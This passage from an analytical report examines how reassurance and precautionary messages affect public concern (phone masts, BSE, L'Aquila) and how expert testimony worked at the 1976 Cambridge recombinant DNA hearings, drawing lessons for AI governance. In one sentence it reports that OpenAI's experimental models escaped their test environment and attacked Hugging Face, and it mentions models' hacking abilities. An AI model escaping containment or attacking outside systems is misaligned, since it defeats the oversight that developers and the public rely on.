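The experiment is also fairly small for the number of comparisons it allows. Six sources and two kinds of risk make twelve groups of about 53 people, or about 106 people per source. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

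2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. That comes to 0.38 for a comparison of two sources overall and 0.54 within one kind of risk. If AI companies were only slightly less credible than scientists, the experiment would probably miss it. Trust in government and in companies may also work differently in China, so even a clear result would need repeating before anyone applied it to Americans' reactions to Anthropic or OpenAI.

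## What reassurance does to concern

Reassuring messages about a hazard often fail to lower concern, and some experiments have found that they raise it slightly. They do the most damage when officials confidently deny a risk that turns out to be real. This evidence comes from studies of power lines, mobile phones, beef, earthquakes and vaccines, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### Denial, control and precaution

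Someone who wants to calm the public can deny that a risk exists, say that it is under control, or announce precautions against it. Officials often mix these messages, but listeners have to believe something different to accept each one.

A speaker who denies a risk is telling listeners that the probability of harm is at or near zero. Those who believe the speaker should become less concerned. But a denial includes no information about safeguards, so it doesn't reassure anyone who doubts it.

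A claim of control, such as "exposure limits protect the public", implies that there would be danger without the limits. Listeners then have to decide whether the people who set and enforce the limits are competent and share their priorities.

A precautionary message announces protective measures against an unproven risk. Listeners may relax because someone is protecting them, or conclude that the authorities are worried. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, set out both predictions and knew of no earlier experiment that had tested them.

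Bayes' rule, applied above to companies' warnings, implies that the choice between them depends on how much more likely the authorities are to take precautions if the technology is dangerous than if it is not.

A sensible person could find a precaution alarming. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. They also think the authorities would take precautions 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't. An announcement of precautions then raises their estimate to 25%. To feel safer than before, they have to believe that the precautions remove more than 60% of the danger, since 25% × 0.4 = 10%. If the authorities take precautions against every new technology, the announcement doesn't change the listener's estimate, so even a weak precaution makes them feel safer.

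### Power lines and mobile phones

Researchers first noticed that information could raise concern when they tested material meant to be balanced. Morgan, Slovic and colleagues (1985), in *Powerline frequency electric and magnetic fields*, gave 116 well-educated opinion leaders information about the fields around power lines and household appliances. Their concern rose by a modest but statistically significant amount, and a lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the rise. They wanted modest regulation of transmission lines and little or none of appliances such as electric blankets.

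MacGregor, Slovic and Morgan (1994), in *Perception of Risks From Electromagnetic Fields*, tested a brochure that explained the risks from a scientific perspective. Oregon residents rated the risks before and after reading it, 60 in 1990 and 139 when the study was repeated in 1993. Specific parts of the brochure strongly influenced readers' beliefs about how the fields might cause harm. One plausible reason is that most readers had few firm beliefs beforehand, so its account of what scientists do and don't know supplied most of what they thought about the subject. But some may have answered differently the second time simply because the first questionnaire had made them think about power lines.

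Wiedemann and Schütz used random assignment, which avoids that problem. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog", a popular term for the fields from phones and phone masts. Every version said that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. Some versions then added one of three precautions:

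- The commission recommends keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities demand that nobody build masts near schools, day care centres or hospitals.
- Switzerland has made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only that the limits were adequate, as measured on a seven-point scale. Going by the published test statistics, which text people read explained about 5% of the variation in their answers. A second experiment, with 84 people, used a different precaution: letting residents help decide where to put masts. Reading about it did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

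These results are weaker evidence against precautions than they first appear, because two of the three precautions in the first experiment did not come from the body giving the reassurance. Local communities that demand masts be kept away from schools are contradicting the commission, and a country that adopts much stricter limits is in effect doing the same. Readers of those versions may have been reacting to a dispute. Only the advice to keep exposure low came from the commission, and its effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074).

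Wiedemann and Schütz also varied whether the text said that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about the current protection. Adding this statement had no measurable effect on perceived threat, trust or how good people thought the science was. The researchers suggest that one sentence may have been too weak a test.

Wiedemann and his colleagues soon reported the same pattern in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, where precautions raised concern and did not increase trust.

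In 2000, Britain's Department of Health issued a leaflet about the possible health risks of mobile phones. *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* reports a national survey of 1,742 people about the leaflet, but a survey can't separate the leaflet's effect from the worry that led some people to read it. *Precautionary advice about mobile phones* (Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 2008) is more informative because it reports an experiment, with 173 people. Participants generally took precautionary advice as a cause for concern rather than as reassurance. But Barnett and colleagues also found that worry was largely what made people intend to follow the advice. An authority that wants people to protect themselves may therefore have to accept some of the concern it causes.

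### Larger samples and smaller effects

Later research suggests that telling people about precautions raises their concern slightly. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the experiments and found that precautionary information raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect. Across all the studies, the review found no significant effect on perceived risk from electromagnetic fields in general.

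Small experiments can't reliably detect an effect of that size. The second Innsbruck experiment compared two groups of 42 people, so it had an 80% chance or better of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Significant results from studies this small tend to exaggerate the true effect.

Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, ran a much larger test with 1,717 Australians. Some participants read nothing, so the test also shows the effect of a plain statement of safety. The table gives average ratings of how dangerous a phone's electromagnetic fields are during a call, from 1 (not dangerous at all) to 7 (very dangerous).

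| What people read | Danger | Danger without precautions | Danger with precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.07 | 4.30 | 3.08 |
| Current limits are safe | 4.21 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| Limits are safe, and ways to reduce exposure | 4.35 | 4.55 | 3.11 |
| The same, and why those ways work | 4.50 | 5.05 | 3.03 |

All three ratings rose slightly when people were told that the limits were safe. Adding precautions to the text raised two of them a little further and lowered the third, the rating of danger with precautions. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Boehmert and colleagues concluded that the earlier effect had not replicated. Their result is still compatible with the pooled estimate, because the general danger rating differs between the second and third rows by about 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.26.

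Boehmert and colleagues also tried to make the message less alarming. In earlier focus groups, people had found it contradictory for an authority to say there was no evidence of harm and then advise caution. One participant concluded, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". The researchers therefore told some readers that the advice was only for people who wished to reduce their exposure, but this made no difference.

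Explaining why the precautions worked made readers more convinced that measures such as using a headset were effective, but it did not have the result the researchers wanted. Readers' rating of the danger with precautions barely changed, while their rating of the danger without them rose by half a point. People who learn how much a headset reduces their exposure also find out how much they were getting before. An AI company may face the same problem, since readers of a detailed account of the safeguards that stop a model from hacking also learn that the model can hack.

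One research team published two recent studies of the 5G phone network, based on surveys in Germany and Greece in spring 2024. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), with 1,448 participants, found that advice on reducing exposure raised only one of its measures of perceived risk, and only in Germany. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), with 2,169 participants, distinguished how worried people felt from how dangerous they thought phones were.

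The advice raised the rating of danger without precautions by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It had no significant effect on worry (up 0.13 points) or on trust in the authorities (down 0.02). Some participants also read an explanation that precaution, unlike prevention, deals with unproven risks. This left them significantly more worried than people who had read only the basic information. Greeks averaged 4.30 for worry and Germans 2.55, a difference much larger than any of these effects.

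Even when a precaution raises concern, the added concern may not affect people much. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues sat 137 people in front of a fake wireless router. Those who had first read precautionary advice did not report more symptoms than those who had read only the basic information. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which 30% of people reported high concern about electromagnetic fields in a questionnaire, although the topic mattered little in their daily lives. Another 13% reported high concern and the topic did matter in their daily lives.

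The type of precaution may explain part of the difference between older and newer results. The newer studies mostly tested advice that readers could follow themselves, and in the 2026 study this advice made them more confident that they could reduce their own exposure. The older studies often described what authorities were doing or what others demanded. Precautions about AI are nearly always the second kind, since an ordinary person can't restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview or secure a developer's test environment. The older experiments therefore resemble AI announcements most, but they were smaller, so it is hard to predict how large the effect would be.

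### British beef

Questionnaires that people complete minutes after reading a text can't show what happens when a reassurance later turns out to be wrong. The British government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, is the best-documented case.

Government vets identified BSE in cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. That November the government banned the cattle organs thought most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. Ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a cat had developed a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

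On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

The Phillips Inquiry, led by a senior judge, concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and feared an irrational public scare. But they had treated the Southwood report as settling the question, when it was a provisional opinion with a serious warning. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that the affair had damaged confidence in what governments say about risk.

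The reassurance also weakened the safeguards, because when a regulator tells the public that a precaution is hardly necessary, the people who have to enforce it hear the same message. The inquiry found that many people who had to carry out the rules on cattle organs did not believe BSE threatened human life, and that this affected how rigorously they applied the rules.

The officials were nearly right about the size of the risk. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the new disease, or about three in a million. If ministers had said in 1990 that the risk to any one person was probably very small but that they couldn't rule out a new fatal disease, that statement would have remained credible after the 1996 announcement. "Beef is safe" did not, because people took it as a promise.

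### The L'Aquila earthquake

The Italian city of L'Aquila had months of small tremors before April 2009. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists don't accept. On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought a commission of experts to the city. The day before, in a phone call that police recorded, the head of the department described the meeting as a media operation to calm people.

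The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview before the experts met. He said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy, and he agreed when the reporter suggested that residents relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was bad seismology, because each step up in magnitude releases about 32 times more energy, so roughly a thousand magnitude 4 tremors release as much as one magnitude 6 earthquake. At the meeting, the experts called a large earthquake unlikely but said that nobody could rule one out.

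A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that their families had traditionally gone outdoors after strong tremors but stayed inside that night because officials had reassured them. Bereaved people may overstate how much a broadcast influenced them, so nobody can know how many lives a more careful statement would have saved.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution was about how the seven had assessed and communicated the risk, but many newspapers reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted everyone except De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public not to worry, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that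 outcome a year later.

Tremors like those in L'Aquila usually end without a major earthquake. A blanket denial is tempting because it will usually turn out to be correct. But someone who issues the same denial about twenty unrelated hazards, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has an 18% chance of being wrong at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). An AI company that declares every new model safe takes a similar risk, although the chance of a serious failure is much less certain for AI.

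### Announcements with and without uncertainty

BSE and L'Aquila are single cases, and people remember them because they ended badly. Batteux and colleagues (2022), in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested the same idea in a randomised online trial. British adults read either a confident government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine or one that acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then received information about the vaccine's effectiveness that conflicted with the confident announcement. Vaccination intentions and trust in the government fell more among people who had read that announcement.

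The trial compressed into a few minutes what took the British government years with BSE, and participants may react less strongly to an invented announcement than to a real minister who has misled them. The bad news was also that a vaccine worked less well than people had hoped, not that a product was dangerous. Even so, the trial supports the Phillips Inquiry's account with evidence that does not depend on hindsight.

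It also makes the Innsbruck result more useful. If admitting uncertainty had alarmed people there, officials would have had to weigh that immediate alarm against the later benefit. Wiedemann and Schütz did not detect any such alarm, at least from one sentence.

### When reassurance can work

Officials still have reason to reassure people about small risks. Needless fear is a harm in itself, and an authority that stays silent leaves the subject to people like Giuliani. The evidence suggests that reassurance is more likely to work under some conditions.

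Reassurance may depend partly on whether people trust the source. In the 2026 study by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, people who trusted the radiation authorities more were less worried, but the correlation was only −0.29. Trust therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in worry, and some of that may be because worried people lose trust. Trust probably matters most for claims that a risk is under control, since people can seldom inspect the controls themselves.

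Another is that the safeguards are specific. The Australians in the 2016 experiment rated the danger of phones at 4.65 without precautions and 3.08 with them, a much larger difference than any of the texts produced. Asking the two questions together probably encouraged different answers. Still, people seem willing to believe that a concrete measure makes them safer, even if hearing about it also makes the danger more vivid.

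Outsiders should also be able to check whether the safeguards work. After BSE, Britain set up the Food Standards Agency, which has the power to publish its advice instead of giving it only to ministers. Publishing advice lets an agency build a track record, because people can compare the advice with what happened. An equivalent claim about an AI model would be "an independent tester could not make this model break into our network in 500 attempts, and here is the report". That is narrower than saying the model is safe, but an expert can dispute it and the company can correct it without breaking a promise. No experiment has yet compared such a claim about AI with a general denial.

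### The "hoax" posts and the White House accord

In September 2026 the White House gave the American public all three forms of reassurance within about two weeks. Worry had been growing since OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and according to Gulf News, Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work within the companies, the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

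President Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", and compared the idea to the investigation of his links with Russia and to warnings about climate change. He described AI and data centres as the greatest engine of economic development in history. He said that the United States must not lose the AI race to China, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

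Trump also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Stan (2026) quotes this post in *I am the Hoax Buster*, an article on The Next Web, and notes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported Trump.

His question is a good one, but it has more than one answer. Companies that ask for regulation that would ruin them could be sincere, because the request goes against their own interests, but Trump took it as grounds for suspicion and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. The Axios article *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a possible motive. They portrayed the backlash as a coordinated campaign connected with the elections and with the growing threat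 from open-source AI, which anyone can download and which competes with the big companies' products. But if the companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, they must expect to survive it, which conflicts with Trump's claim that it would bankrupt them.

The argument about China concerns what the United States should do rather than whether AI is dangerous. A person could believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose the United States slowing down alone. Trump also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security warned that AI endangered the country's national security. His main concern was that foreign powers would use it against China, which is as much a reason to race as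 to slow down.

The posts contain a denial (the takeover is a hoax) and a claim of control (a strong president is enough). The denial concerns an event that may never happen, so it could go unrefuted for years, but one serious incident would discredit it, as happened with "beef is safe". The claim of control names no safeguard that anyone could inspect. People who already have confidence in Trump may find it reassuring, but others have no independent reason to.

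On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which, in his words, the companies would "self-police". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The auditor is the part most likely to reassure people, provided that outsiders see what the auditor finds.

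People who heard both messages may have wondered why the companies need an auditor if the danger is a hoax. The same kind of tension troubled the phone users in the focus groups. The two messages can be consistent, because the accord could deal with established problems such as hacking by AI agents, while the denial concerned robots taking over the world. It is unknown whether listeners drew that distinction.

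### What the polls can and cannot show

Polls from September and October cannot isolate the effect of the posts or the accord. Politico's pollster interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, some before the posts and some after. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question in August and again in the week after the posts, but many other events occurred between the two polls.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only the warnings and the posts changed people's answers. The three-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos found would be the same whether the warnings added three points and the posts did nothing, the warnings added six and the posts removed three, or the warnings added one and the posts backfired and added two.

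Comparing Republicans with Democrats does not solve the problem. If the gap between them widened after 14 September, the posts might have calmed Republicans or alarmed Democrats, but so might the party leaders' other statements.

The accord is slightly easier to assess, because some polls began after it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, conducted from 7 to 15 October. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let the companies regulate themselves. One respondent, a nurse who uses AI at work, said companies left to regulate themselves mostly do so in their own interest.

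In this poll, most Georgia voters still wanted more than self-policing a week or two after the accord. There is no earlier Georgia result for the same question, so the accord may still have had an effect. Nationally, about two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation both in the summer and in mid-October. If either reassurance had greatly reduced the demand for regulation, that share should have fallen, unless new alarms pushed it back up. But these questions measure policy support, and someone could feel less worried after the accord and still want a law.

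No pollster appears to have published a question asking directly whether the posts or the accord made people feel safer. The answers would be weak evidence anyway, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and might answer according to what they think of Trump. A randomised experiment would work better. Researchers could show one group the "hoax" posts, another the terms of the accord, a third both and a fourth neither, then measure concern and estimated probability separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for mobile phones, they would need about 610 people in each group, or roughly 2,450 in all, slightly fewer than the 2,545 in ABC's October poll.

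## What technical testimony does at hearings and inquiries

When experts contradict each other in front of decision-makers, the technical question usually stays open, and the argument shifts to who should control the technology and who should bear the risk. The classic studies cover a power station, an airport and genetic engineering, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. In the genetic engineering case, a small review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, managed to weigh the technical claims, but it had advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI.

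### Two planning disputes

In *The Political Impact of Technical Expertise* (1975), the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin compared two construction disputes. In upstate New York, an electricity company wanted to build a nuclear power station on Cayuga Lake, and scientists at nearby Cornell University argued that its warm waste water would harm the lake. In Boston, the port authority wanted a new runway at Logan Airport, and nearby residents objected to the noise. Both developers hired consultants to show that their plans were sound. Their opponents then found their own experts, who attacked the consultants' data and assumptions.

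Nelkin concluded that the conflict reduced the political influence of experts on both sides. People accepted advice more because it supported the position they already held than because of its technical quality. The opponents also didn't need evidence as good as the developers'. A developer's claim to the right to decide because it knows the most is much weaker once a qualified critic raises serious doubts, even if the critic hasn't shown that the plan is unsafe. Both developers eventually gave up. Many residents had objected to having no say in the decision, and developers could not resolve that objection by measuring noise or water temperature.

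In *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie*, Nelkin (1986) called scientific expertise an essential political resource and argued that whoever controls the production of scientific knowledge exercises power. An AI developer has this kind of power when it alone can test an unreleased model.

### Why more science may not settle a policy

*Science Speaks to Power* (1986), by David Collingridge and Colin Reeve, argues that scientists agree most easily when they choose their own questions, work within one discipline and lose little by being wrong. In a policy dispute, politicians set the question, it spans several disciplines, and a mistake could kill people or ruin an industry. Each side therefore examines the other's evidence much more harshly than an ordinary colleague would. Almost every study has some weakness, so further research gives both sides more to attack.

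People at hearings challenge technical evidence when they disagree about the policy. When everyone already agrees, nobody has a reason to check the evidence, so weak studies pass unchallenged, and the science doesn't decide the outcome in either case.

In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge questioned whether technical disputes are a special problem. He compared workers and managers who argue over whether an industrial chemical is poisonous with people who argue over farm subsidies, which have little to do with science.

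Scrutiny can narrow a dispute. Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview did so by separating the model's ability to exploit known flaws from its ability to find new ones. But the review came two months after Anthropic had decided who could use the model. Political decisions move faster than scientific consensus, as Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*.

### The Cambridge hearings

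Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some scientists feared that bacteria carrying it could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 they agreed to postpone certain experiments, and in 1975 they worked out safety principles at a conference at Asilomar, California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, then wrote guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

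Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. In February 1976, it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The notice mentioned renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a Boston weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings.

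The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning acronyms, because most people in the room were laypeople. He also wanted an absolute guarantee that the experiments carried no risk.

Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast that uses recordings of the hearings, includes the replies. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist whose own research was at stake, said that no known dangerous organism had ever come out of a recombinant DNA experiment. Councillor David Clem asked what he would do if he produced one. Ptashne replied that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and that the risk was smaller than that of crossing the street. Clem said Ptashne hadn't answered the question. Jonathan King, a molecular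 biologist at MIT, testified against the laboratory. He said that people in MIT's labs got sick, and he compared the NIH guidelines to letting the tobacco industry write the rules on tobacco safety.

Councillor Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel Prize winners could not agree, he would have to decide as a layman, and he sided with the objectors. Councillor Clem realised he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how scientists had produced the guidelines. He asked Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. His point was that people with a stake in an activity should not also regulate it. Within two evenings, the hearings had moved from the risks of bacteria to who should control the research, much as the disputes in Nelkin's study had moved from technical questions to control.

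Vellucci wanted to stop all recombinant DNA experiments for at least two years. On 7 July the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. (King was a member of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists.) The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

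### How the review board worked

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the members. In an August letter to the city council, he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). If the board combined supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of biologists would have repeated the dispute that had brought the matter to the city, because nearly all biologists who understood the subject had a view on it.

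He appointed residents instead. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a nun who was secretary to a hospital board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The board also included a doctor certified in infectious diseases and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People, so it was not entirely lay or neutral. But no member did recombinant DNA research. The first chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, became chairman.

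Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. Its members could hire consultants, see laboratory designs and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. Park and Thacher (1977) write in *Dealing With Experts* that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months from NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and activists. *A Controversy On Tape* notes that board members cross-examined experts on both sides.

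Krimsky later said the members had learned from the questioning that scientists who called the research free of risk often had little hard data. These scientists argued from analogy, deduced particular claims from evolutionary theory and extrapolated from a few results. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. Members could make these criticisms without doing any molecular biology, but they needed someone to ask repeatedly how a witness knew something and another expert to judge the answer.

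The board reported to the city's health department on 21 December 1976, and the council received its findings on 5 January. The board recommended that the research go ahead, but under stricter rules than the NIH's. The table compares the NIH guidelines with the ordinance the council then passed.

| Matter | NIH guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had to comply | Projects with NIH funding | Anyone doing the research in the city |
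| P4 experiments | Allowed in P4 laboratories | Banned |
| P3 experiments | Specially weakened bacteria for some | A strain that rarely survives outside the laboratory (known as EK-2), or a safer one, for all |
| Oversight | A committee at each institution | The same, plus a five-member city committee |

According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge required each institution's committee to include representatives of laboratory technicians. The City Council's ordinance also required institutions to write a procedures manual and train their staff. The board wanted the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers so that researchers could detect diseases that took years to appear.

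Scientists on both sides praised the board. In *DNA, Eventually*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper, Dalton quotes George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, on the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the EK-2 rule for P3 laboratories was strict enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that the rule added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

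On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. He also filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

### What made the board able to judge

The narrow question helped a great deal because the board's members did not have to agree about the philosophical issues raised by genetic research, which the board said were beyond its task. Park and Thacher regretted the board's decision to leave these issues out, because they thought the most important questions were who would profit from genetic engineering and how people would use it. But a board that took on those questions might never have finished.

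It also had options between approval and a ban. The NIH had already sorted laboratories and bacteria by how well they contained an organism, so members could demand a safer combination without first calculating the probability of an escape. A precaution that barely hinders research can be worthwhile even against an unlikely harm, as Hayes implied, though researchers disagreed about how much the precautions hindered them. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city banned work that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed.

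The board's independence also mattered, though Sullivan could easily have chosen less independent members. The board wrote that its broad membership had kept concern about a ban costing the universities money and staff out of its deliberations. Park and Thacher thought a citizens' board could challenge respected experts only under conditions that are rarely available, including members willing to question scientific authority and a strong minority of local scientists who opposed the research. Without dissenters such as King and Wald, the board would have had to find the weaknesses in Harvard's case on its own.

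Later evidence suggests the hazard was smaller than the board feared. Tests at a P4 laboratory were reassuring, researchers developed weaker bacteria, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that Harvard turned its planned laboratory into offices. Some of the city's extra rules may have been unnecessary. But the board had to decide before most of that evidence existed, and its rules were much easier to relax than Vellucci's ban would have been to undo.

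### Did the process reduce concern?

The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) states that residents "feel protected by the process" and contrasts them with fearful residents of outlying towns. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that an open process that informed and involved citizens led to a strict ordinance, which unexpectedly created good conditions for business. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, chose Cambridge partly because the city had already held its debate.

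Events in neighbouring Somerville seem to support this. In 1981 Ptashne's new company wanted to open a laboratory there, where there were no such rules. He told residents that he "would be willing to swallow anything we make in the lab". About 200 people came to discuss the plan, and his statement did not reassure them. One said, "You don't have to be a Nobel Prize winner to know that accidents happen." The company looked elsewhere and moved to Cambridge the next year.

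None of this shows that the board calmed anyone. When Biogen applied to Cambridge in 1980, a former board member told the council that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". No residents came to oppose Biogen's larger plant in 1982, but by then the company was promising jobs and tax revenue in a struggling district, and five more years had passed without a disaster. People can also stay away from a hearing because they are tired of the subject. Biogen's enquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, so for some time residents who felt protected by it were mistaken.

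### What does not carry over to AI

Cambridge could regulate recombinant DNA because the feared harm would begin in a building that the city could inspect. Even so, Councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists barred from their laboratories would work in basements in nearby Belmont. A city has far less control over an AI model, because a company can train it in one place and sell access everywhere. Local councils have power over data centres, but moving one elsewhere would not make the model safer.

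Harvard's critics also knew the techniques as well as its supporters did, since both groups were molecular biologists working with similar equipment. Because AI developers control access to their unreleased models, a review board on AI would need legal power to demand test results and have its own experts repeat the tests. It would also lack a shared scale of safeguards. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but other companies do not have to follow them.

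Time may be the greatest difference. The Cambridge board took about four and a half months from appointment to report. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the hacking ability of the best AI models doubles every 4.7 months. A board that took that long to evaluate one model would report on a system that newer ones had already overtaken. It could reduce this problem by judging a developer's procedures for testing and release, as Clem did with the NIH guidelines, because procedures change less often than models.

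Other parts of the method would transfer more easily, such as choosing members without a stake and having people with time to read question witnesses directly. Most legislators don't have months to spend on one narrow task, as the board did.

### How officials revise their beliefs

Officials may also misread evidence that nobody disputes. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), by the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, reports experiments in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers saw results from evaluations of development programmes. Participants paid too little attention to how precise a result was, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse.

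Bayesian updating shows how much variance neglect can matter. If an official's prior belief and a study's error both follow a normal distribution, the revised estimate should be

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (x − m),

where m is what the official expected, s is the standard deviation of that expectation, x is the study's result and e is its standard error. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study finds a rise of 8. If the study's standard error is 1, the official should move to 7.4. If it is 6, the official should move only to 3.2. Someone who ignores precision will give the same answer in both cases.

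Tests of AI models often produce imprecise results. Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate attack simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in April. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A result of 30 in 100 would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%. An official who hears "30%" in both cases and overlooks this difference in precision will be equally confident in each.

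The finding about good news is harder to apply because officials may differ on what counts as good news. An official who wants AI to bring economic growth might welcome a model that is more capable than expected, while one responsible for computer security might welcome a model's failure to break into a network. Vivalt and Coville's participants were judging aid programmes that nearly everyone wanted to succeed, so their optimism may not predict how officials react to warnings.

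Research on officials and AI has so far mostly measured their attitudes and attention. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, although a majority supported government oversight. Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Too much happened in that year to attribute the change to expert evidence.

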